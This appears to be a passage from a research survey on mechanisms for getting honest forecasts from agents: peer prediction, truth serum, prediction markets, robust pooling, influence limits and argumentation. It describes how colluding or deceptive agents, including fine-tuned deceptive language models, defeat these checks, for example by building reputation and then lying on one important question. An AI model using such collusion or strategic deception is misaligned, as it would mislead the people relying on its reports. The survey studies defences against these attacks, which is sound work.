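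Colluders can defeat the correction by varying their answers in a way both can predict. If Alice and Bob say "yes" to odd-numbered questions and "no" to even-numbered ones, they always agree on the same question and agree half the time on different questions. They earn 0.50, about six times as much as honest agents. Shuffling the questions separately for each agent prevents this scheme, but Alice and Bob could base their answers on the length of the question instead.

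### Cheap signals and shared errors

Agents can end up in the same position without conspiring. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but experts know it is Maine. An expert who expects their answer to be compared with those of non-experts has reason to withhold the right answer.

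In their model of essay grading, half the essays are good. 80% of good essays are well written, and 80% of bad essays are badly written. A grader who reads for quality gets a signal that is right 70% of the time, while a grader who only checks the writing judges the writing correctly 90% of the time. Under the corrected payment, two careful graders earn 0.08 and two who only check the writing earn 0.32. Two who only check the essay's length, which is unrelated to quality in this example, earn 0.50.

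Taken alone, the writing signal matches the essay's quality 74% of the time, slightly more often than the quality signal does. But graders who use it make the same mistakes on the same essays, so a majority vote of ten of them is right only about 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for ten careful graders. The payment favours the less accurate group because it rewards any agreement beyond chance, including agreement on shared mistakes. AI models that learned the same misconception from the same training text would also be rewarded for it.

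Kong and Schoenebeck's remedy assumes that better-informed agents know what less-informed agents believe. For example, a grader reports her own judgment and, optionally, what someone who only checked the grammar would say. The mechanism can then pay more for information that the grammar check does not already explain. It requires either prior knowledge of how the levels of expertise relate to each other or enough questions to estimate this from the reports. It would still treat an error shared by the best-informed agents as expertise.

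### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's 2004 paper *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* describes a method that needs only one question and does not require the sponsor to know the prior. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The score has two parts.

The information score for answer k is log(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ), where x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who chose k and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. This score is positive when an answer is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the group predicted. The prediction score is α × Σ x̄ₖ log(yₖ/x̄ₖ), where yₖ is the respondent's own prediction and α is a positive weight that the sponsor chooses. The prediction score is highest, at zero, when the respondent predicts the shares exactly.

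Suppose a very large group has a prior of 1/2 and each respondent's signal is correct 70% of the time. An honest respondent with a "yes" signal predicts that 58% will answer "yes", and one with a "no" signal predicts 42%. If the event is true, 70% answer "yes", and the geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 52.6%. With base-2 logarithms, the information score is then 0.411 bits for "yes" and −0.625 for "no". If the event is false, these scores swap. A respondent with a "yes" signal thinks the event is 70% likely to be true, so her expected information score is 0.100 if she honestly answers "yes" and −0.314 if she answers "no". Honesty is an equilibrium because each respondent expects the others to underestimate how common her own answer is.

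This argument requires a common prior, meaning that respondents' predictions differ only because their signals differ. The signals must also be independent given the truth. The original proof also requires a group so large that one person's answer does not noticeably change the shares. Witkowski and Parkes (2012) designed a version for yes-or-no questions that works with as few as three people.

If everyone says "yes" and predicts that everyone will, all scores are zero. Honest respondents in the example average 0.100 × (1 − α) bits, so at α = 1 they score no higher than people who ignore their signals. Lowering α raises the score for honesty, but it also helps a colluding minority. Suppose a fifth of the group agree to answer "no" while predicting that only 1% will. Their predictions make "no" look surprisingly common. At α = 0.1, each colluder scores at least 0.84 bits whatever the truth,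 compared with an average of 0.09 for respondents in an honest group. At α = 1, the colluders lose more from their bad predictions than they gain from their answers.

If shared training gives all respondents the same signal and they know it, they all give the same answer and correctly predict unanimity. The Bayesian truth serum then scores them zero, whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

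The truth serum collects separate reports. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen wanted a single forecast built up in sequence, as in a market, and their design uses the last forecast as a substitute for the missing outcome. Each agent sees the earlier forecasts and reports once. After every report, the market stops with a fixed probability. The agent who happens to be last is the reference agent. If the final forecast is r, an agent who moved the price from q to q′ receives

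b × [r log(q′/q) + (1−r) log((1−q′)/(1−q))].

With b = $100 and base-2 logarithms, an agent who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.7 in a market that ends at 0.9 earns $36.32. The last k agents receive a flat fee instead.

An agent can sometimes profit by misleading the reference agent. Suppose Alice and Bob have honestly reported "yes" signals, which puts the price at 0.845. Carol also has a "yes". Reporting it moves the price to 0.927 and earns her $4.48 on average. Pretending to have a "no" would move the price to 0.70. If the reference agent believes her and has only its own 70% signal to add, she earns $5.71 by lying, because her false report pulls the final forecast towards it. If the reference agent can draw on two honest signals that Carol has not seen, she earns only $2.58 by lying, which is less than she would earn by reporting honestly.

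*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* proves in general that misleading the reference agent is no longer profitable once that agent has enough independent information. The number of extra signals the agent needs is k, which is why agents within k steps of the end receive a flat fee. Two are enough in Carol's example, but it would take seven if the price were already 0.99, so a sponsor has to choose a k large enough for extreme prices.

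The random stop keeps agents from knowing whether they are close to the end. To average 40 participants with k = 7, the sponsor sets the stopping probability at 1/40, which gives each agent a 16% chance of receiving the flat fee. The sponsor could also place k trusted agents at the end.

The proof assumes that agents are risk-neutral, share a prior, apply Bayes' rule and have signals that are independent given the outcome. Every signal must also carry a minimum amount of information. Shared training breaks the independence assumption. If the two agents after Carol are copies of one model with the same signal, and both know it, they supply only one signal between them, and Carol can again gain by lying.

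If nobody moves the price, agents earn only the flat fee, so they have little reason to do nothing. But if colluders control the whole market, one can move the price from 0.5 to 0.99, the rest can leave it there, and the first earns $91.92 to share with the others. The proof that honesty is profitable covers only agents who deviate alone.

### Tests with people

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people choose the honest equilibrium when other equilibria are available. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, 1,988 workers played 861 games. In each round, the players visited a house that was equally likely to be one of two types. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise gave out gummy bears. Each player privately received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid the players according to how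 their claims compared. Games lasted 20 or 30 rounds, and players saw a summary of the others' earlier claims but could not talk to each other.

| Payment rule | Honest play pays, per round | Coordinated uninformative play pays | Games that ended in coordinated uninformative play | Games that ended in honest play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, matching on "M&M's" pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 on "M&M's", $1.20 on "gummy bears" | 46% on "M&M's" | about 5% |
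| Three players, both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on "gummy bears" | under 4% |
| Four players, unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players, $0.90 for the fourth | under 5% | none |
| Four players, unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

Players reached the profitable but uninformative agreement without communicating. Exit surveys showed that some players under the second rule deliberately chose "gummy bears" because those sweets were slightly more common. Removing or penalising unanimity stopped the coordination but did not produce honesty. In the two four-player versions, between 16% and 20% of players were honest throughout, and many others reported more or less at random.

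In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honest reporting takes no more effort than strategic reporting. The flat payment also removed the other players and any reason to lie, which weakens the comparison. Playing repeatedly with the same partners may also have made coordination easier. None of the rules subtracted the agreement between reports from different rounds. With that correction, honest players would have earned 0.125 of the stake and players who always said "M&M's" would have earned nothing, but the experiment does not show whether people would have responded to the difference.

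The truth serum has done better in questionnaires. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. One-third of the items did not exist, so the researchers could detect false claims to recognise them. The serum heavily penalised those claims, and participants whose pay depended on their scores made fewer of them than the control groups. The difference remained even when participants had competing incentives to exaggerate, which is good evidence that the serum can reduce overclaiming.

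John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, used the serum in an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists. Respondents with the incentive admitted to more questionable practices, especially the less defensible ones. Nobody could check the answers, so reading this as greater honesty assumes that psychologists rarely confess to things they have not done. That assumption seems reasonable. Gao's players coordinated by using a running summary of one another's answers, which these respondents did not have.

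*Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets on a live polling platform and found that they performed similarly. This supports using peer prediction on a wider range of questions, but it does not show that individual participants were honest or that either method would withstand a determined manipulator.

### Tests with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate expert model estimates the probability of one model's answer, both with and without seeing a second model's answer. The second model's score is the logarithm of the probability estimated with its answer minus the logarithm of the probability estimated without it. They prove that if everyone shares a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium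 gives any agent a higher score. A large and diverse enough pool of participants and experts can replace the shared prior. Both results concern a model that deceives alone.

In the main training test, they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over those with low scores, using 120,000 pairs and no answer key. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

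Small experts often detected deception better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert cannot work out the answer itself and so relies more on the other models' answers. But the pattern is uneven. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model competed, the honest one scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter expert. A sponsor who picks the wrong expert can therefore reward deception. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidate experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method still requires some outcomes that can be checked.

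Collusion remains a serious problem. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models earned less than honest ones when only one member was deceptive, but more when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models still earned more when the group had two deceptive members, and results were mixed when it had three.

A fixed expert can reward an empty convention because its probabilities don't account for the convention. Suppose they are based on honest participants whose signals are correct 70% of the time, with a prior of 1/2. The expert then gives a "yes" a probability of 50% before seeing another participant's "yes" and 58% after. Two models that always say "yes" score log₂(0.58/0.50) = 0.214 bits each time, while honest models average 0.019. An expert that had learned the convention would set both probabilities to 100%, and the score would be zero.

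Most of these experiments used copies of one model, so honest answers might have scored well because they resembled each other. To check, Qiu and colleagues ran a test with three honest and three deceptive models from different families, and small experts kept their advantage. This makes resemblance a less likely explanation, but all the families could still share errors learned from similar training data. A model that repeats a common misconception scores well because it makes its peers' answers easier to predict, while the method penalises a model that answers correctly.

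Results by subject do not rule out this possibility. The correlation between a subject's average score and its average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where shared misconceptions seem more likely. Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that results are weaker outside science and mathematics because models' prior beliefs differ more in those subjects.

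## Theory of limited influence: pooling rules that bound the harm one agent can do

Scoring rules, markets and peer prediction work only on agents that want the payment more than whatever they could gain by lying. A group can instead choose a pooling rule under which no single report can do much harm, whatever the agent's motives. Such a rule also limits how much any single report can improve the forecast.

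### One extreme report

Suppose three agents report 0.7, 0.7 and 0.01. The mean is 0.47 and the median is 0.7. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.275, because 0.01 is −4.595 in log-odds and outweighs the two 0.7s, which are 0.847 each. Weighting each report in that average by the absolute value of its log-odds gives 0.042. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) use this weighted rule for InfoDelphi, a panel of language models, reasoning that agents with stronger evidence make more extreme forecasts.

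The third agent's report of 0.01 could be a lie, in which case the median seems the obvious choice, or it could come from an honest agent with decisive evidence, such as an employee who has seen the cancelled contract. With a prior of 1/2 and independent signals, adding up the log-odds of all three reports gives the correct forecast, 0.052, if the third report is honest. If it is a lie that carries no information, the correct forecast uses only the other two reports and is 0.845. The table shows how much each rule adds to the expected Brier score in the two cases.

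| Pooling rule | Forecast | Added Brier score if 0.01 is honest | Added Brier score if 0.01 is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.47 | 0.175 | 0.140 |
| Log-odds average | 0.275 | 0.050 | 0.324 |
| Median | 0.7 | 0.420 | 0.021 |
| Log-odds average weighted by extremity | 0.042 | 0.0001 | 0.645 |

A pooling rule that limits a liar's influence also limits an honest expert's. The median is a better choice than the extremity weights unless the group is at least 60% sure that the third agent is honest. If the group thinks honesty and lying are equally likely, it should forecast 0.45, which happens to be close to the plain mean. No formula that uses only the three reports can do well in both cases, because the reports are the same in both. To tell an honest expert from a liar, the group needs other information, such as the agent's track record or the contract.

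The rules also differ in how far one agent can move the pooled forecast. In a group of n, one agent can move the mean by at most 1/n. The log-odds average has no such limit, since a single report of exactly 0 makes it 0 however many others disagree. A group can restore a limit by refusing reports below 0.01 or above 0.99, although that also restricts an agent who is rightly certain.

### Medians and trimmed means

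A trimmed mean drops the k lowest and k highest reports and averages the rest. If no more than k agents are dishonest, every remaining report falls within the range of the honest ones. With ten agents and two reports dropped at each end, two agents who report 0 cannot pull the forecast below that range, but if a third also reports 0, one zero stays in the average. The median trims as much as possible, and it stays within the honest range as long as fewer than half the agents are dishonest.

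When honest agents disagree, liars can move the pooled forecast a long way without taking it outside the range of honest reports. Suppose five honest agents report 0.7, four report 0.3, and two liars then also report 0.3. The median falls from 0.7 to 0.3, while the mean falls only from 0.52 to 0.48, and a mean that drops two reports at each end falls from 0.54 to 0.47. The median therefore protects well against outlandish lies but poorly against plausible ones, which a competent liar will choose.

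Both rules also waste information when everybody is honest, because they treat independent pieces of evidence as repetitions of one another. In the earlier example of four "yes" signals and one "no", the correct forecast was 0.927, but the median of the five individual forecasts is 0.7 and the mean is 0.62.

### The best error any rule can achieve

Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, asked how well any pooling rule can do when some experts are adversaries. Each expert answers "yes" or "no". Honest experts report their signals. The adversaries, a fraction γ of the group, know the true answer, see everyone else's reports and collude. The group does not know how the honest signals are correlated. A rule's regret is its expected loss minus that of an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports and knows the correlations. The best rule has the smallest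 worst-case regret.

When the loss is the distance |p−y| between forecast and outcome, they proved that the trimmed mean is optimal up to a certain share of adversaries. With an even prior and honest signals that are right 70% of the time, its worst-case regret is

0.3 × (1−γ) / (1−2γ).

This is 0.30 with no adversaries, 0.34 when they make up 10% of the group, and 0.40 at 20%. At two-sevenths, or 29%, it reaches 0.50, which is what a rule that ignored every report would get. The reports become worthless well before half the agents are dishonest because, in a large group with independent signals, the right answer gets only half the votes if two-sevenths of the members always give the wrong answer and the rest are right 70% of the time. The share of adversaries that makes the reports worthless rises to 44% if honest signals are right 90% of the time and falls to 17% if they are right 60% of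 the time.

Adding more experts doesn't help in this worst case, because the honest experts may all be wrong together. The plain mean has a worst-case regret of 0.37 with 10% adversaries and 0.44 with 20%. Trimming, though popular, lowers these figures by only 0.03 or 0.04.

With squared error, as in the Brier score, the best rule also pulls the forecast towards the middle. For the same 70% signals, the forecast stays between 0.34 and 0.66 when 10% of the group are adversaries, and between 0.40 and 0.60 when 20% are. The group has to know the prior and the reliability of honest signals to use this rule. Guo and Kong show that a group that knows neither can't guarantee doing better than if it always forecast 0.5, even if everyone is honest.

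A pooling rule's average performance can be much better than its worst case. Guo and Kong trained 100 image classifiers on different parts of one dataset and added adversaries that always contradicted the honest majority. A majority vote and a randomised version of the trimmed mean were both right about 96% of the time, compared with 98% for a single model trained on all the data. When there were few adversaries and they answered at random, simple averaging did better than the theoretically optimal rule, which was too conservative. This was an easy case for any rule because the individual classifiers were roughly 85% to 90% accurate.

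The guarantees are weaker when experts report probabilities and the group does not know who is well informed. If one honest expert knows the answer is 1 and the others know only that the prior is 1/2, the informed expert reports 1 and a single adversary can report 0. The group sees one 1, one 0 and 0.5 from everyone else, and it would see the same reports if the answer were 0. Its best forecast is therefore 0.5, which gives a regret of 0.25 however many honest experts there are. By comparison, *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) cites a method that keeps worst-case regret to 0.0226 for two honest experts whose signals are independent given the outcome.

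Guo and Kong also relate the damage to the value of individual honest experts. Let S be the most that changing k reports could move the ideal forecast. Under squared error, the regret that k adversaries can force is between αS²/4 and S², where α is the probability of the rarest set of honest reports that can occur. Adversaries can therefore force little regret when no small group of agents knows much, but more when a few agents hold decisive evidence.

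### The influence limiter

A group that answers many questions can make agents earn their influence. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes a method, first published in 2007, for websites that recommend books, films or articles. Attackers can easily create false identities on such sites, and by 2007 people were already selling favourable votes on Digg, an article-sharing site.

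The group first chooses how many false identities, n, it wants to withstand and how much total damage, c, it will tolerate. Every new identity starts with a reputation of c/n. When an identity with reputation R proposes a forecast, the group's forecast moves only a fraction β of the way towards it, where β is R or 1, whichever is smaller. After the outcome, the identity's reputation changes by

β × (Brier score of the forecast it found − Brier score of the forecast it proposed).

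With c = 1 and n = 100, a newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.01. If the current forecast is 0.7 and the newcomer proposes 0.01, the forecast moves to 0.693. The newcomer's reputation then rises to 0.015 if the event does not happen and falls to 0.001 if it does.

Two Brier scores differ by at most 1, so an identity can't lose more than β, and its reputation never falls below zero. Because the Brier score is convex, moving part of the way to a bad forecast does no more harm than the reputation the identity loses. An identity's net harm over all questions is therefore at most the reputation of c/n it started with, and n identities together can do at most c. An attacker can't increase its total reputation by having one identity spoil the forecast and another repair it, because the second gains no more from the damage than the first loses. Unlike trimming, the method works whatever share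 of the participants are attackers.

This protection also limits the influence of honest newcomers. Suppose a newcomer's proposals would improve the Brier score by 0.1 on every question. Her reputation grows by 10% each time, so she needs 49 questions to get from 0.01 to full influence, and the group ignores most of what she knows until then. Protection against 10,000 false identities instead of 100 would raise the wait to 97 questions. In general, the information lost from each honest participant grows with the logarithm of n/c. Resnick and Sami proved that any method with the same protection must lose about that much in the worst case, because no method can quickly distinguish an informed participant from a lucky guesser. Therefore, no useful system can withstand an unlimited number of false identities, which is a good reason to make identities hard to obtain.

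The guarantee counts only the immediate change in the forecast, not any harm done when a false report misleads later participants. Resnick and Sami consider this harm a more serious threat in recommender systems than in markets, because attackers can easily predict how a well-known algorithm will respond. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a related design for communities whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The worst-case loss per member under this design does not depend on the size of the community.

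### Track records when experts want influence

Multiplicative weights is an older machine learning method for using track records. After each question, the group multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − η × loss, where η is a learning rate. Experts with more weight have more influence on the next forecast. In this literature, regret means the group's total loss minus that of the best single expert. A method has "no regret" if the average regret per question shrinks to zero as the number of questions grows.

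Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, studied experts who misreport to gain weight in the pooled forecast. Their motivating case was FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined opinion polls and rated pollsters largely by absolute error. Absolute error is not a proper score, so an expert who believes an event has probability 0.49 minimizes expected error by reporting 0. In the paper's example, a second expert is certain the event will happen. The two beliefs average 0.745, but the experts report 0 and 1, which average 0.5.

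With honest experts, the standard rule, which always backs the side with more total weight, has a long-run loss of at most twice the best expert's. With selfish experts, its loss can be four times what the best expert's honest beliefs would have incurred. Roughgarden and Schrijvers restored honesty by basing the weights on proper scoring rules, which lowered the limit to 3.41 times, or 2.62 times for a randomised method. They also proved that, under mild technical conditions, no-regret methods are impossible when the experts are selfish and the group's loss is absolute error.

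They found that the standard weights already reward honesty if the group uses squared error instead. This holds even for colluders who want to maximise their combined weight, because each expert's weight depends only on her own reports.

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, objected that experts care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight gives nobody more influence. When experts care about shares, squared error no longer guarantees honesty. Suppose there are ten equally weighted experts and η = 0.5. Nine report 0, and the tenth believes the probability is 0.5. If the event happens, the other nine lose half their weight, so each unit of weight she keeps gives her a larger share than it would if the event didn't happen. She therefore does best by reporting 0.62, which gives her an expected share of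 12.66%, compared with 12.57% if she reports honestly.

Their solution, the Weighted-Score Update, treats each expert's share as money that she bets against the others. The new share is

old share × [1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss of the group)].

The shares always add up to 1, and an expert's new share falls linearly as her own loss rises. Under a proper scoring rule, the honest report therefore maximises her expected share. In the same example, reporting 0.62 would lower her expected share from 11.13% to 11.06%. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) shows that, in the broad class of methods that update shares directly, honesty is always an expert's best strategy only if the update works as a bet in which one expert's gains are the others' losses.

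With K experts and T questions, the method's regret is at most 2√(T ln K). For ten experts and 10,000 questions, that is 303 in total, or 0.03 per question. The bound per question is much looser with fewer questions. For the same ten experts and the 267 games of a National Football League season, it is 0.19, close to the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would score.

The method performed better than that in practice. When Freeman and colleagues ran it on forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight football contest, it did almost exactly as well as a standard multiplicative method, although Hedge, another standard method, did better than both. They gave every method the same recorded forecasts, so the test measures how much accuracy is lost by using the honest rule but doesn't show whether forecasters would have behaved differently under it.

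The proof of honesty covers experts who look only one question ahead. Experts who plan further can sometimes gain by misreporting, though the gain was negligible in Freeman and colleagues' examples. Freeman and colleagues also adapted the forecasting-contest lotteries of Witkowski and colleagues for these experts, so that the group follows whoever has won the most. This method makes honesty optimal, but they could not prove that it has no regret, and it was less accurate on the football data. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) offers a method that makes honesty optimal for forward-looking experts and has no regret.

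### A good record and one important lie

An agent can be accurate on many small questions and then lie on an important one. Medians and trimmed means ignore track records, so the earlier accuracy gives the lie no extra weight. The lie counts as one report and cannot move the forecast outside the range of honest reports, although it can still shift the forecast toward one side when those reports are almost evenly split.

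The influence limiter is more exposed to an agent that builds up a reputation and then misreports. An agent that improves the Brier score by 0.1 per question reaches a reputation of 5 in about 89 questions. Suppose that on the next question the honest forecast is 0.9, the event is going to happen, and the agent moves the forecast to 0.01. This worsens the group's Brier score by 0.97, but the agent's reputation falls only to 4.03, which still gives it full influence on the following question. The guarantee holds because the agent has done more good than harm in total, but it doesn't protect the group if the last question mattered more than all the others.

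The Weighted-Score Update has the same weakness. With ten experts and the learning rate for 10,000 questions, an expert who beats the rest by 0.05 per question takes about 5,800 questions to reach a 90% share of the weight. If she then reports 0.01 while the others report 0.9, the group's forecast is 0.10. If the event happens, her share drops only from 90% to 89.87%. A regret bound of 303 is too loose to prevent one forecast this bad, and the honesty result doesn't prevent it either, because it assumes that she wants only influence. Researchers have also tried credibility scores based on past accuracy in groups of language models, where an agent could attempt the same attack.

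A group can fix the influence limiter by weighting harm by each question's importance. If the important question matters 1,000 times as much as a small one, an agent with a reputation of 5 may move the forecast only 5/1,000 of the way to its proposal. The limiter then bounds the total weighted harm. But the same restriction applies to an honest expert with the same record. Gaining 0.1 reputation per small question, she would need about 10,000 of them before she could move the forecast all the way to her proposal. Someone must also decide how important each question is before the forecasts come in.

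For a single high-stakes question, a sponsor may do better to use track records only to choose the panel, and then pool the members' reports with a trimmed mean. An agent can still earn a place on the panel by building up a good record, but that record gives its report no extra weight. This protects the group if the honest members largely agree and no single member holds the decisive fact.

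## Formal and simulated argumentation: hidden and false arguments

A group that pools only numbers cannot tell whether a member who reports 0.01 is lying or is an employee who has seen the cancelled contract. If agents must also give reasons, the others can examine and answer them, and sometimes notice that one is missing. Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of AI, have studied how much this protects a group. Most of their work consists of proofs and simulations, which can show how hiding or inventing an argument affects a group's conclusion but cannot show how often real agents do so.

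### Argument graphs and the launch example

An argument graph is a set of arguments joined by attack relations and, in some versions, support relations. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced the abstract form in 1995. It records only which arguments attack which, not their content. A separate rule then determines which arguments to accept.

Grounded semantics is a cautious rule of this kind. It accepts every argument that has no attackers and rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected. It repeats these steps until nothing changes and leaves the remaining arguments undecided. Every graph has exactly one grounded outcome.

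Suppose a team is forecasting whether a product launch will be late. Argument P is "the launch will be late". Argument A, "the parts arrived early", attacks P. Argument B, "the parts were faulty", attacks A. At first, only one engineer knows about B.

| Arguments in the graph | B | A | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, A and B | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| P and A, with B withheld | absent | accepted | rejected |
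| P, A, B and a fabricated argument C that attacks B | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| The same four, with B and C attacking each other | undecided | undecided | undecided |

The team concludes that the launch will slip if the engineer reveals B, but that it will not slip if she withholds B. When she withholds it, nothing in the graph shows that an argument is missing. Her silence reverses the conclusion because B is the only counterargument to A. In the earlier example of five independent signals, one agent's silence only lowered the group's forecast from 0.927 to 0.845.

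If a colleague reveals B, the engineer can still get P rejected by inventing C, "the inspector tested a different batch". This has the same effect as withholding B, but C is a specific claim that somebody can check. If the inspection record shows the right batch number, the record attacks C, and the rule accepts B and P again. Even if the team finds C only as credible as B and lets the two attack each other, every argument ends up undecided, which may be enough to prevent a warning.

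### When silence gives an agent away

An agent that withholds information makes no claim that others can check, but its silence can be informative. The economist Paul Milgrom showed how silence can inform in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), using the example of a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot falsify them.

Suppose the engineer has a test report that grades the parts from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with every grade equally likely. She wants the team to think well of the parts. If she never showed the report, the team would assume the average grade of 3, so she gains by showing a 4 or a 5. The team then knows that silence means a grade of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so she gains by showing a 3. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so she also shows a 2. She now stays silent only when the grade is 1, so the team can infer the grade from her silence. Economists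 call this process unravelling.

It requires the team to know that she has the report and which way she wants the forecast to go. Showing the report must involve no expense, effort or penalty for her, and the team must be able to confirm that it is genuine. The team must also be sceptical enough to treat her silence as a sign that the report counts against the forecast she wants.

Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), studied company managers whose investors cannot tell whether they have any news to disclose. Unravelling then stops partway, because an agent with bad news can pass for one with no news. Suppose the parts' score can fall anywhere between 0 and 100 with equal probability, and the team thinks there is a probability h that the engineer has tested them. She hides every score below

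100 × s / (1 + s), where s = √(1 − h).

At this score, showing the report and staying silent leave the team with the same estimate. If the team is 50% sure that she has tested the parts (h = 50%), she hides scores below 41. If h is 90%, she hides scores below 24. Even if h is 99%, she can still hide scores below 9, so a small doubt is enough to let her hide the worst results, which are usually the most important for a forecast.

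Under grounded semantics, silence has no effect on the result, because only the arguments in the graph count. The team can represent the silence by adding an argument such as "the engineer tested the parts and has not shown the report", which attacks A. If the parts were sound, she can answer by showing the report. This is fair only if she did test them, so a group that wants to use silence as evidence should record who has had access to what. It also helps if someone with the opposite interest has the same evidence, because that person will reveal B whatever the engineer does.

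### When revealing everything is the best strategy

Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson's *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (2008) looks for conditions under which no agent gains by hiding an argument, instead of trying to detect hidden arguments. In their model, each agent wants the group to accept as many of its own arguments as possible, and can hide arguments but not invent them. The group applies grounded semantics to the arguments the agents reveal.

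They found that revealing everything is every agent's best strategy if no agent holds arguments that attack one another, directly or indirectly. An indirect attack is a chain with an odd number of attacks. In the launch example, B harms A, which is one attack away, but helps P, which is two attacks away. If every chain from one of an agent's arguments to its others has an even number of attacks, revealing that argument can only help the others or leave them unchanged, so the agent has no reason to hide it.

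Suppose the engineer holds A, B and a further argument Q, "our trade-show booking is safe", and a colleague holds P. B attacks A, A attacks P, and P attacks Q, so B indirectly attacks Q through a chain of three attacks. If the engineer reveals everything, the rule accepts B and P and rejects A and Q, so only one of her arguments is accepted. If she hides B, the rule accepts both A and Q. She does better by hiding B, even though B does not attack Q directly.

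The chains can include other agents' arguments, so the condition has to hold for every argument anyone might contribute. An organiser can check this when the possible arguments are known in advance, as in a dispute over a fixed set of documents. In an open forecasting debate, a list of the possible arguments would already contain most of the information the organiser wants the agents to reveal.

The result also depends on what agents want. An agent with a stake in the outcome may care about only one conclusion and willingly give up its other arguments. *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* (Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, 2009) covers this case and also considers agents that can lie. For an agent that wants only one argument accepted, hiding an argument helps only if that argument has an odd chain to the favoured one. Lying is harder to rule out, because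 an agent whose favoured argument has an attacker can invent an argument that attacks the attacker, as C attacks B. No graph can prevent this unless the group can verify arguments or penalise false ones.

### Suspicion and excuses

Takahashi and Yokohama, in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, model the listener as well as the speaker. They start from a classification by the logician Martin Caminada, who separates lying from making an argument without knowing whether it is true ("bullshit") and from hiding a known argument ("deception"). The first two are forms of misreporting. The third, which their model deals with, is withholding.

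Each agent has its own argument graph and a prediction of the other agent's graph. A speaker's argument is dishonest if grounded semantics does not accept it in the speaker's own graph. A listener finds the argument suspicious if grounded semantics does not accept it in the listener's prediction of that graph. The prediction can differ from the real graph, so a listener may suspect an honest argument or miss a dishonest one. A suspicious listener can point out the argument that the speaker seems to be hiding, and the speaker must immediately give an excuse that attacks that argument.

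In their example, Alice wants Bob to apply to Professor Charlie's laboratory. She tells him that Charlie is generous. Bob replies that she knows Charlie is strict and that Bob dislikes strict professors. She then has several possible excuses:

- If she claims that Charlie isn't strict because he gave her an excellent grade for a mediocre report, Bob answers that several students failed. She has no reply, and the exchange ends with her exposed.
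- If she admits that Charlie is strict but says that his connections will help Bob's career, she clears the suspicion honestly.
- If she denies that Charlie is strict and then dismisses the failures as a rumour, she may persuade Bob with two dishonest excuses, provided he doesn't know the facts against the second one.

Takahashi and Yokohama prove that a speaker who has made an honest argument can always answer a suspicion about it with an honest excuse. They also give conditions under which a dishonest speaker can clear every suspicion, roughly that the speaker has an answer to each objection the listener can foresee. A well-informed liar is therefore in a strong position, because someone who knows the subject has both facts to hide and excuses for hiding them.

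The guarantee for honest speakers assumes that the listener never thinks the speaker knows something they don't. If Bob wrongly believes that Alice already knew Charlie was strict, she may have no counterargument, because she has only just found out. The protocol treats anyone without an excuse as dishonest, so Bob's mistake can hurt Alice even if she was honest. In Dye's model, by contrast, managers benefit when the audience is unsure what they know.

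*Pitfalls in Practical Open Multi Agent Argumentation Systems* (Andrew Kuipers and Jörg Denzinger, 2010) discusses malicious agents that exploit limits on how much other agents can reason. Grounded semantics makes this easy, because one unanswered attack is enough to reject an argument. If the team can check ten claims before its deadline and a liar makes eleven attacks on B, at least one goes unanswered and B is rejected. Limiting the number of arguments per agent would help, but it would also restrict an honest expert with a lot to contribute.

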